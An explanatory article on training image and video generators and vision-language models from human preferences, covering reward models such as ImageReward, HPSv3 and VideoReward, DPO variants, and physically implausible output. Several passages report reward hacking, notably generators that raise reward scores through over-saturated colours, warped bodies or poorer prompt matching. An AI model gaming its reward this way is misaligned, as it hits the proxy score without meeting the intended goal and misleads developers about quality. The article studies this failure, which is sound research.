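# Human preference training for image, video and vision-language models, and the problem of physically implausible output

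## What does it mean to train an image or video model on human preferences?

In preference training, people compare two outputs that an AI model produced for the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. This method is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a number for each one (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. In RLHF, the reward stands in for human judgement, which developers need when nobody can write a rule for a good result. For example, a program can check a sum, but no comparable rule can determine whether a clip of a breaking wave looks convincing.

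Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of Atari games and trained a game-playing program on those choices. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous. Makers of image and video models have since adopted it. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents a family of image and video generators, describes this kind of training as crucial to making the output of such models realistic, appealing and faithful to the prompt.

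Two kinds of model learn from human preferences. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image or video and text, and responds in text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about how many chairs are in a room. A generator takes a written prompt, sometimes with a starting image, and produces an image or video.

Developers first pretrain models in both families on very large collections of material, much of it from the web, which teaches the models to imitate that material. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of how developers refine video generators, that a newly pretrained generator tends to reproduce the average web video, often with motion blur, static scenes and careless composition. Preference training then steers the model towards what people choose rather than what is common. Lambert notes that it also provides examples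 of what to avoid, which imitation lacks.

### From comparisons to a score

Training on human preferences begins with preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a label recording which one a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers of text models ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is even more true for video, since almost anyone can pick the better of two clips but hardly any annotator could film the ideal one. The datasets are large. InstructGPT's reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. For video, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used twelve models to generate clips from 16,000 prompts and hired professional annotators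 to judge 182,000 pairs.

A label of this kind only records that one output beat another. Training needs a number for any single output, including outputs that no person has ever looked at. So developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

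P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two clips have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, judges should prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 when the preferred clip leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so the pairs that the network ranks wrongly influence its training most.

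The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own and does not show that a clip is acceptable. The basic formula also cannot record that both clips in a pair are wrong. If both show a dropped ball hanging in the air, the annotator can still prefer one of them, and the reward model then learns to raise the score of a physically impossible clip.

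It also assumes that everyone who labels pairs shares one underlying scale. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model that ignores those differences can be biased. Labels from an annotator who knows how heavy cloth falls count as much as labels from one who has never thought about it.

### Training towards the score without drifting away

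With a reward model in hand, developers train the original model to produce outputs that score higher. Left to itself this goes badly. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a model under pressure to score well can drift towards outputs that exploit its mistakes. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write p for the model in training and p_ref for a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

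E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the outputs x that the model in training produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of the logarithm of p(x)/p_ref(x) over those same outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that the old one seldom made. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

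This problem has an exact solution:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce two clips, and one has a reward one point higher. With β = 10, the trained model is only 1.1 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring clip as the other. With β = 1 it is 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 times. The smaller β is, the further the trained model shifts from the starting probabilities toward high-reward outputs.

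The formula only reweights what the starting model could already produce, so an output with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But the reweighting can be drastic. If the starting model makes a certain clip once in 10,000 attempts, and that clip scores one point above all the others, then at β = 0.1 it makes up about 69% of the trained model's output. This helps if the rare clip is the one in which the water pours properly. If the reward model gave the extra point in error, training makes a rare, flawed clip the usual result.

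Nobody can compute the solution directly, because the rescaling would require summing over every possible image or clip. Training algorithms approach it step by step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt.

### Diffusion, rectified flow and the missing likelihood

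Most current image and video generators use diffusion or the closely related method of flow matching. In diffusion, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a training image in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse this process (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*). To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

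Rectified flow, a form of flow matching that many recent video models use, replaces the gradual corruption with a straight line. Let x_0 be a real clip and x_1 a sample of noise of the same size. (Some papers number the two ends the other way round.) The mixture at time t, between 0 and 1, is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the velocity, x_1 − x_0, which is the direction and speed of travel from clip to noise. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise, its value halfway along is 0.2, and its velocity is −1.2 throughout. Generation runs in reverse, starting at −0.4 and subtracting the velocity until the pixel reaches 0.8. In real use, many clips could have led to the same noisy mixture, so the network predicts an average over them. The generator therefore has to take many short steps, updating the predicted velocity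 as the picture forms.

Video generators usually do this on a compressed encoding of the clip, then turn the result back into pixels. The compression makes large models practical. According to Li and colleagues, it also makes fine details of timing harder to access, which makes motion harder to control precisely in later training.

The formulas in the previous section use the probability of a finished output, but the network does not produce one for the finished clip at any point in this process. A VLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a whole answer is the product. If the three words of the answer "two red chairs" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 as they appear, the answer has a probability of 0.36. For a diffusion generator, one would have to add up the probabilities of every route through the noise that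 could have ended in the same clip, which Li and colleagues describe as generally intractable.

Researchers work around this by following a single denoising path. They treat each step as an action with its own probability and add up the log-probabilities, or they substitute a quantity that is easier to compute. In the usual set-up that Ma and colleagues describe, the model receives only one reward, when the clip is complete, and training has to spread the credit or blame over all the steps. Some video generators avoid the problem because they produce clips as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces text, but most work on preference training concerns diffusion. Methods developed for text therefore work almost unchanged for VLMs, and most generators can use them only in approximate form. When preference training makes a generator worse, the cause may be the reward or the approximation.

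### What "correct" can mean

A generated picture or description can be wrong in several ways. One is that it can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the input. If the prompt asks for a red cup on a blue plate, a picture of a blue cup on a red plate is unfaithful. For a VLM, the input is the image, and a caption that mentions a dog when the photograph shows none is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support.

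An output can also conflict with facts about the world. For example, a generator asked for the flag of Japan might draw a green disc on a white field. The disc should be red, but knowing this requires information that isn't in the prompt.

Physical plausibility is the usual term for how far the events shown could occur under real physical laws, regardless of picture quality. A clip may contain everything the prompt asked for and contradict no fact about any country or person, yet still show something that could not happen, such as water staying inside a glass that tips over, or a ball rolling off a table and carrying on through the air at the same height.

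These demands can conflict. A clip that follows the prompt "a stone floats up out of a pond", for example, has to break the laws of physics. Li and colleagues list instruction following and physical plausibility as separate aims, and count gravity, collisions, object persistence and simple cause and effect under the latter. They group physical plausibility with motion quality, though these two can also conflict. Pretrained video models often generate scenes that barely move, because less movement means fewer visible errors. Training them to produce livelier motion creates more chances to get the physics wrong.

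A preference label does not record which of these considerations decided it. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives an example from text, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answer was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and included advice to check recent sources. The judge preferred the second answer, which was correct at the time. But it was also longer, more polite and more careful, and the label does not show whether the judge chose it for its accuracy or for those other qualities. A reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs, in which the accurate answer is preferred even though it is more clumsily written.

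Asking judges narrower questions helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues' annotators compared clips separately on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. None of those questions was directly about whether the events could happen. A reward trained on such answers, or on overall liking, is a general preference reward. A physics reward is meant to score only whether the events shown obey physical laws.

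### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the result of optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal. They trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in turn. A reward built to predict human preference led to glaring, over-saturated colours. A reward based on an object detector led to plain scenes arranged around the requested object, and the scores for human preference and aesthetic quality fell as the detector's score rose. Under every reward, including a combination of those two, the generator produced structural faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body fused with the head of a bear. In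 video, Li and colleagues list exaggerated motion, over-smoothed movement and local improvements that mask failures elsewhere in the clip as examples.

A physically impossible clip can also score high without reward hacking, because viewers may actually prefer it. Suppose they prefer a glossy shot in which a dropped wine glass bounces like rubber to a dull one in which it breaks. A general preference reward that ranks the bouncing glass first has predicted their preference correctly, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm the ranking. Reward hacking calls for a more accurate reward model or a larger β. If the reward already measures liking accurately, developers who want plausible physics have to ask the judges a different question or measure the physics some other way.

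## How are human judgements of images and videos turned into a reward model?

To build a reward model, developers must decide who judges the outputs, what question the judges answer and which network learns from the answers. Researchers worked out a pattern for still images in 2023, and most video reward models of 2025 and 2026 follow it.

### Image rewards since 2023

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts that users had written for an image generator, with four to nine generated images for each. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated every image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four images gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. After two months the team had 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

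The team started from BLIP, an existing network that relates images to text, added a small network that outputs a single score, and fitted the combined model with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model soon began to memorise its training pairs, so they kept some of BLIP's weights fixed. The final model, ImageReward, predicted the annotators' choice in 65.1% of 6,399 pairs from new prompts. Guessing would give 50%, and the similarity score of CLIP, another network that matches images with text, gave 54.8%. The annotators agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator would have. More labels of the same kind helped little, raising accuracy from 63.1% with 1,000 prompts to 65.1% with 8,000.

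Accuracy also varies with what a prompt asks for. *DPOK* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning for image generators, checked ImageReward against human labels and found 86% agreement on prompts about colour, 80% on location, 74% on counting and 65% on complex prompts from real users. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because people gave yes-or-no verdicts for the simple prompts, and pairs built from those probably differ more clearly than images ranked next to each other.

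*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected choices from ordinary users instead. In its web app, a user writes a prompt and picks the better of two images or declares a tie. When the user picks one, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that the dataset contains 584,000 choices over 38,000 prompts. PickScore, the reward model trained on the dataset, adapts CLIP. The users know what they wanted from their prompts, which hired annotators have to guess. But users' tastes differ, and PickScore combines them into one scale. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same choices to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users who made the most comparisons.

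The Human Preference Score (HPS) series began with about 25,000 choices by users. Its second dataset had 798,000, and its third, in 2025, had 1.17 million. In the training part of the second dataset, a single annotator ranked each group of four images, and each ranking gave six pairs. The 645,090 training pairs therefore come from only 107,515 rankings, and one careless ranking can put six bad pairs into the data.

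Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had between nine and nineteen people judge most of the pairs in the third dataset. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They chose by aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence, and the team trained only on pairs with high agreement. For images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, the team used the choices of Midjourney's users. Filtering by agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes contested cases. If most annotators like a picture and a few reject it because a shadow falls the wrong way, the filter may remove the pair, and the few objections then have no effect on the reward model.

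HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. It also outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the spreads. With no spread, a two-point lead gives an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the same lead gives about 82%, and a label that contradicts it adds a penalty of 1.7 instead of 2.1. A doubtful label therefore changes the network less when the predicted spreads are wide. Switching to the stronger network improved accuracy more than adding spreads did. On the third dataset's test pairs, a CLIP model with the same training reached 63.5%, Qwen2-VL with ordinary scores 76.3%, and Qwen2-VL with spreads 76.9%.

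### VideoReward: the clips and the questions

Developers can apply an image reward to a clip by scoring each frame and averaging the scores. But a single frame of a cup in mid-air looks much the same whether the cup is speeding up, slowing down or hanging still, so a video reward needs human judgements of whole clips.

Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, VideoReward, on their 182,000 labelled pairs. The team came from several universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator. They gathered prompts from the internet, sorted them into eight categories such as animals, food and vehicles, and had GPT-4o expand them. The twelve generators, released between June 2023 and September 2024, produced 108,000 clips of three to six seconds. Each pair contains two clips that different generators made from the same prompt.

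Three annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text, choosing A, B or a tie for each. If they disagreed, a reviewer settled the label. The annotators also scored every clip from 1 to 5 on each question, which later let the team compare the two kinds of label. The team set aside 13,000 pairs, whose prompts were not in the training data, to check the model during development.

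The annotation guide lists six criteria for motion quality, one of which is that movement should follow natural physical laws. The other five are continuity between frames, harmonious rather than stiff movement, clean edges around moving things, motion that is easy to identify, and enough movement to avoid a still scene. Visual quality covers everything except movement, including whether the image is objectively reasonable. The reward model receives more detailed instructions, which mention clothing that flows naturally with motion and faces that blink, and specify a low motion score for clips that are largely static.

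Annotators combine all six points into one verdict on motion. Suppose clip A shows a lively street in which a ball speeds up for no reason, and clip B shows the same street with correct but stiff movement. The guide doesn't rank its key points, so annotators have to decide for themselves which flaw matters more. VideoReward's motion score therefore includes some judgement of physics, but nobody has measured how much, and the score is still a general preference reward.

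### Pairs, ties and the place of the prompt

VideoReward uses the smallest version of Qwen2-VL, which has two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It receives two frames per second of video, which is enough to follow a walking person. But a cup falls from an 80-centimetre-high table in 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames.

Liu and colleagues compared training on pairwise comparisons of clips with training on 1-to-5 scores. Pairwise training worked better at every dataset size they tried, and differences between annotators could not explain the result because the same people had supplied both kinds of label. Pairs probably work better because a five-point scale is coarse, and an annotator may give two clips a 4 and still see which is better. On the team's benchmark of newer clips, switching to pairs raised overall accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6% and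 accuracy on motion from 65.6% to 73.5%. The larger gain for motion suggests that people find the quality of movement especially hard to express as a number.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula leaves no room for a tie. It has to discard such labels or force them into a win, and a model trained this way often gave very different scores to clips that the annotators had called equal. Liu and colleagues used a version with an extra number, θ, which is greater than 1:

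P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θ · e^(r_A))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If θ were 1, a tie would have zero probability, and the formula would be the one from the previous section. The team set θ to 5. With equal scores, a tie has a probability of 67%, and each clip has a 17% chance of winning. If clip A leads by one point, the probabilities are about 35% for A, 7% for B and 58% for a tie. If A leads by three points, its probability of winning is about 80%. During training, a tie label now pulls the two scores together. In the trained model, score differences cluster around zero for tied pairs and stay large for clear wins.

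The headline accuracy figures exclude ties, but annotators called about 59% of the pairs a tie on motion. The team also report accuracy with ties included, where a model has to predict A, B or tie. Random scores reach 59% on motion by this measure, because a threshold wide enough to call every pair a tie is right that often. VideoReward reaches 66%, while three rival reward models score 59%, no better than always answering "tie".

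The position of the prompt also affects the scores. In a vision-language model of this kind, each position in the input can draw only on what came before it. Earlier reward models computed all their scores from the last position, after both the video and the prompt, so the same clip could get a different score for visual quality when it appeared with a different prompt. VideoReward instead places two special tokens, one for visual quality and one for motion quality, between the video and the prompt. A third token, for the match with the text, comes after the prompt. Each token yields one score, and the overall reward is the average of the three after rescaling.

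This arrangement raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, lowered it slightly on visual quality, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Because the motion token has no access to the prompt, a physically implausible clip, such as a stone floating up out of a pond, gets the same motion score whether the user asked for a magic stone or an ordinary one.

### How accurate the video rewards are, and how they age

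Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward against three other reward models on two benchmarks. VideoScore learned to predict numerical ratings that people gave to clips. LiFT writes a critique, then gives scores from 1 to 3. VisionReward answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip and takes a weighted average of the answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which each model picked the clip that people preferred. GenAI-Bench consists mostly of clips about two seconds long from older generators. VideoGen-RewardBench has 26,457 pairs of four- to six-second clips from twelve newer generators.

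| Reward model | Older clips (GenAI-Bench) | Newer clips (VideoGen-RewardBench), overall | Newer clips, motion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 72.9 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 | 61.0 |
| LiFT | 58.4 | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Random scores | 49.8 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours VideoReward, since its makers also commissioned the labels for the newer clips and asked the same three questions as in its training data. Network size does not explain VideoReward's lead, because LiFT's network has 40 billion parameters, twenty times as many. LiFT's coarse scores do hurt its result, because it often gives both clips the same score and the test then picks a winner at random.

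VideoScore's performance drops the most on newer clips. It comes within about a point of VideoReward on older clips but does no better than chance on newer ones. Its training clips lasted one to three seconds and came mainly from generators that predate Sora, the video model that OpenAI presented in 2024. Glitches between frames are common in such clips. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on them gives too much weight to faults that newer generators have largely stopped making, and may miss fine detail and longer movements. VideoScore therefore has little basis for choosing between two clips that lack the older faults.

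The age of the training clips is the most likely cause of the fall. Harder pairs alone cannot explain it, because VideoReward gets 73.6% of the same pairs right. The use of numerical scores cannot explain it either, because Liu and colleagues' own model of that type, trained on newer clips, reached 70.2%. The underlying networks also differ, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the clips' age.

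Image rewards show the same decline. Ma and colleagues tested several on the second HPS dataset, whose newest images come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, and on their own dataset, which adds recent generators and high-quality photographs. HPS v2's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 65.3%, and ImageReward's from 74.0% to 58.6%. Some of this reflects harder comparisons, since HPSv3 also lost 8.5 points, about half as much as the older rewards, despite training on data of the newer kind.

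A reward can fail on older material too. When Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on GenAI-Bench, they used only its score for how well a clip matches the text. They left out its visual and motion scores because the clips looked so different from its training data. A reward's reliability depends on how closely the clips it scores resemble the ones people labelled. VideoReward's newest training clips come from a generator of September 2024, so its 73.6% accuracy is no guide to how well it would rank clips from the generators of 2026.

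The distance also grows as a generator trains against the reward, because the existing labels don't cover the new kinds of clips it produces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that VideoReward can keep giving high scores when people see a marked decline in quality. Keeping a reward model current therefore takes a steady supply of new labels, and VideoReward's paid human labelling is expensive to repeat.

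### When a model supplies the labels

One way to save that labour is to have a vision-language model judge the clips. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the VideoPrefer dataset this way in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*. They collected four clips for each of 14,000 prompts, including some real footage. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, scored every clip from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt and for video quality. Comparing the scores within each group of four gave 135,000 preferences.

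In a test on existing clips before VideoPrefer was built, GPT-4V agreed with human labels 69.65% of the time, compared with between 53% and 65% for the other models tested. The paper describes GPT-4V's figure as very close to the rate at which qualified human annotators agree with each other, about 70%. That rate comes from earlier studies with other material, however, so it is only a rough guide. The test also covered only how well the clips matched their text, so it gives no reason to trust GPT-4V's scores for video quality, which make up half of VideoPrefer, let alone its judgement of motion.

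The labels were still useful. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model, VideoRM, by adding components to HPS v2 that pass information between frames. On three sets of human labels, HPS v2 applied frame by frame agreed with people's choices 59.3% of the time on average. VideoRM averaged 65.8% when trained on human labels alone, 66.4% on GPT-4V's labels alone, and 67.5% on both. These results show that machine labels can train a reward model to predict people's choices on clips of that period. They don't show that a machine label is more useful than a human one, because the human datasets were smaller than VideoPrefer.

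A single model labelling the pairs tends to repeat the same error wherever the same situation comes up, and a reward model trained on its labels learns the error as if it were a preference. Careless people make more scattered errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Li and colleagues point out that reliable labels for how things change over time in video are scarce and expensive, which pushes developers towards learned evaluators that may bring in biases of their own.

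### Reward models that reason before they score

VideoReward gives a clip three scores without explanation. Several newer reward models first describe the image or video in writing, then judge it. A network trained only on preference labels can often use a shortcut, such as sharper colours, to predict which output people prefer. Written reasoning makes the model name the objects and actions that its judgement is supposed to depend on.

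In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in the usual method, in which the model writes its reasoning and then writes the score as one more token. Standard training treats the possible scores as unrelated words, so if the right answer is 5, writing 4 is penalised about as much as writing 1. Reinforcement learning then gives a single reward to the whole text, which doesn't show whether a mistake came from poor reasoning or a badly chosen final number.

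Their model, DeScore, separates reasoning from scoring. A version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters writes the reasoning. A special token after the text feeds a small network that outputs the score as a number. The team trains this score directly on human preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Early in training, they delete the reasoning at random so that the scoring part has to use the video as well as the text. Later, the model writes eight pieces of reasoning for each clip, and GRPO reinforces the better ones, judged by whether they follow the required format, score individual aspects of the clip correctly and are long enough. The Bradley-Terry training continues during this stage.

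Wang and colleagues trained DeScore on 22,000 human-labelled pairs, compared with VideoReward's 182,000. They tested versions of it on VideoGen-RewardBench, leaving out ties and using only the labels for how well a video matched the text. A version without reasoning reached 58.9% accuracy. Adding reasoning raised this to 65.4%, random deletion to 67.2%, and the full training to 76.8%, compared with 72.2% for VideoReward. Accuracy fell to 64.8% when they dropped the Bradley-Terry part from the later stage, so better-looking reasoning did not by itself produce better scores. VideoScore2, which also reasons before it scores, reached 49.7% in the same test. Both the DeScore and VideoReward teams include people from Kuaishou, so independent tests of DeScore would carry more weight.

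The source of the reasoning is also questionable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the examples for the later stage, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the human label. This filter cannot remove examples that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

DeScore's gains also concern only how well a clip matches its prompt, which annotators judged by its objects, movement, setting, style and camera work. Wang and colleagues say it may be less effective at catching implausible motion and visual artefacts. If the prompt asks for a glass falling off a table, a clip showing this may score well even if the glass falls far too slowly.

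*FIRM-Video* (2026) addresses this kind of error more directly. It assesses a clip separately for instruction following, perceptual quality and "world coherence", with a checklist for each. The checks for world coherence depend on the prompt and on the objects and actions visible in the clip, whereas VideoReward's motion score ignores the prompt. The method compares each item with evidence from the video and bases the score only on items that pass this verification. It then writes up the results as analyses to train a reward model that also uses Qwen3-VL. The training set has 88,044 such assessments of 29,348 clips. On a test set of 250 clips with human scores, the model had the lowest average error overall, though the test set comes from the same team. World coherence is broader than physical law, but scoring it separately at least keeps an impossible event from being hidden in a single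 score for motion.

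## How does a reward change what a generator produces?

Developers cannot compute the ideal reweighting of a generator's clips directly, so they approximate it in several ways. Some methods train the generator on a fixed set of clips already judged by people or a reward model. In others, the generator makes new clips during training and a reward model scores them. The reward can also guide a clip while it is being generated, without changing the generator.

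### Imitating the better clips

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep only the preferred clip from each pair and continue ordinary training on those clips. The generator learns to predict velocities for the preferred clips, but it gets no information about how much better they were or what was wrong with the rejected ones.

Reward-weighted regression also uses the scores. Its input is a set of clips, each with a reward r. For each clip, developers compute the usual squared error between the true velocity v and the network's prediction v_θ, then multiply it by e^r:

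L = E[ e^r · ‖v − v_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

They then adjust the generator's parameters to reduce this total. A clip with a reward of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0, and a clip with a reward of −1 counts 0.37 times as much. These multipliers come from the ideal solution, which a generator can approach by imitating clips in those proportions.

Liu and colleagues, who built VideoReward, adapted this method to rectified flow and called it Flow-RWR. They used the squared error in place of the log-probability that the exact formula requires. They also left out β and the rescaling term, so the scale of the reward model's scores determines how strongly training favours good clips. Since e^r is always positive, the generator still learns to imitate the worst clips, but more weakly.

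### Rewarding the denoising steps

Policy-gradient methods need only prompts and a way to score the results, not a collection of clips. Black and colleagues introduced the best-known early version for diffusion models, DDPO, in 2023. It uses the workaround from the first section, treating each denoising step as an action with its own probability.

A standard diffusion sampler draws the result of each step from a bell curve around the network's prediction, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate. Training scores the finished image, then adjusts the network to make the steps that led to it more probable, in proportion to the reward. The reward can come from any program that returns a number, including an object detector. But a single score covers dozens of steps, so the method needs many samples to identify which changes help.

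If the reward model is a neural network, developers can get much more information from each sample. They can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed, then trace that effect back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. This method is called reward backpropagation, and Xu and colleagues used it with ImageReward in 2023.

Training directly on a reward's gradient is difficult with current video generators. According to Liu and colleagues, the gradient has to be calculated through both a large vision-language reward model and the decoder that turns the compressed clip into pixels, which takes more memory than existing hardware has unless engineers find special workarounds. They also attribute the risk of reward hacking partly to the reward being differentiable. Following the gradient can lead to real improvements, but it can also lead to small changes that raise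 the score without improving the clip.

### Direct preference optimization for video

DPO rearranges the formula for the ideal solution so that developers can fit the generator directly to preference labels, without a separate reward model. If a trained model p is that solution, the reward of a clip must equal β · log(p/p_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both clips in a preference pair share a prompt, so the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

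This still requires the probability of a finished clip, which diffusion and flow models do not supply. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published for image generators, uses the error in predicting noise as a substitute. A smaller error on a clip stands for a higher probability of producing it. Flow-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses the error in predicting velocity:

L = −E log σ( −(β/2) · [ ‖v^w − v_θ(x_t^w, t)‖² − ‖v^w − v_ref(x_t^w, t)‖² − ( ‖v^l − v_θ(x_t^l, t)‖² − ‖v^l − v_ref(x_t^l, t)‖² ) ] )

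The label w marks the preferred clip and l the rejected one. The model being trained predicts v_θ, and the frozen original (the reference model) predicts v_ref. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first two terms compare the two models' errors on the preferred clip, and the last two compare their errors on the rejected clip. The loss falls when the trained model fits the preferred clip better than the reference model does and fits the rejected clip worse.

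Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Liu and colleagues set β to 500. If the error on the preferred clip then falls by 0.002 and the error on the rejected clip rises by the same amount, the bracket becomes −0.004 and the loss drops to 0.31.

However, the loss also drops to 0.31 if the error rises by 0.002 on the preferred clip and by 0.006 on the rejected clip. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, identify this as a basic weakness of the method. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can fall even as the generator gets worse at both clips. In their experiments at ByteDance, training often collapsed and produced videos with a grid-like blur.

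To fix this, they add the ordinary supervised error on the preferred clip to the loss, which penalises the generator for fitting that clip poorly. They report better results than standard DPO from both human judges and an automatic benchmark. Liu and colleagues also saw quality deteriorate badly when they trained too long with Flow-DPO. They limited the damage by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

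Suitable pairs are also hard to collect. Du and colleagues' professional annotators took about ten days to label 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% of the data had both a good preferred clip and a clear difference between the two. The team therefore tried using real footage as the preferred clip and a generated version of the same scene as the rejected one. This requires no labelling, and the real clip is sure to show something physically possible. But real and generated clips differ in many ways, including sharpness and texture, and the loss does not isolate the difference that matters.

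### What Flow-DPO did to a video generator

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on an internal research model with one billion parameters. They used VideoReward to relabel the training pairs, based on the average of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. They then trained separate copies of the generator with supervised fine-tuning, Flow-RWR and two versions of Flow-DPO.

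The two versions differ in how β depends on the noise level. The error in the predicted noise is 1 − t times the error in the predicted velocity, so translating Diffusion-DPO exactly into velocities gives a weight of β(1 − t)², whereas the second version keeps β constant. The exact weight is 0.81β at t = 0.1, when the clip is nearly clean, and 0.01β at t = 0.9, when it is almost all noise.

The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained model's clip higher than the original model's, on prompts from the public VideoGen-Eval collection. A figure of 50% means no overall change.

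| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% |
| Flow-RWR | 59% | 70% | 48% |
| Flow-DPO with β(1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| Flow-DPO with constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% |

With constant β, all three scores improved. With the exact translation, the generator made clips that scored well for looks and motion but often matched the prompt less well than before. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and also report visual artefacts. They suggest that the smaller weight at high noise levels holds the generator less tightly to the original, so it over-adapts to the reward at those levels. This may also explain why another team's earlier attempt at DPO for flow models made the generator worse.

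With the β(1 − t)² schedule, text matching fell sharply, to 28%, only when it shared the reward with visual and motion quality. When the team trained for text matching alone, the version with that schedule won 56% of comparisons on the same prompts, against 65% for constant β. Averaging the three scores allows such a fall because a large gain on two can outweigh a loss on the third.

### One model as trainer and scorer

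Liu and colleagues deliberately used VideoReward both to label the training pairs and to determine which model won. This is a fair way to compare training algorithms because, if VideoReward defines what counts as better, every method has the same target and the win rates show which one reaches it most effectively.

VideoReward labelled the training data, so its scores are a poor way to find out whether the videos improved. It picks a different video from the one people prefer in about a quarter of the pairs where people have a preference. If it scored saturated colours too highly, for example, its labels would train the generator to produce them, and its scores would then count them as a success. We therefore can't tell from a 91% win rate whether the clips became better or only moved closer to VideoReward's mistakes.

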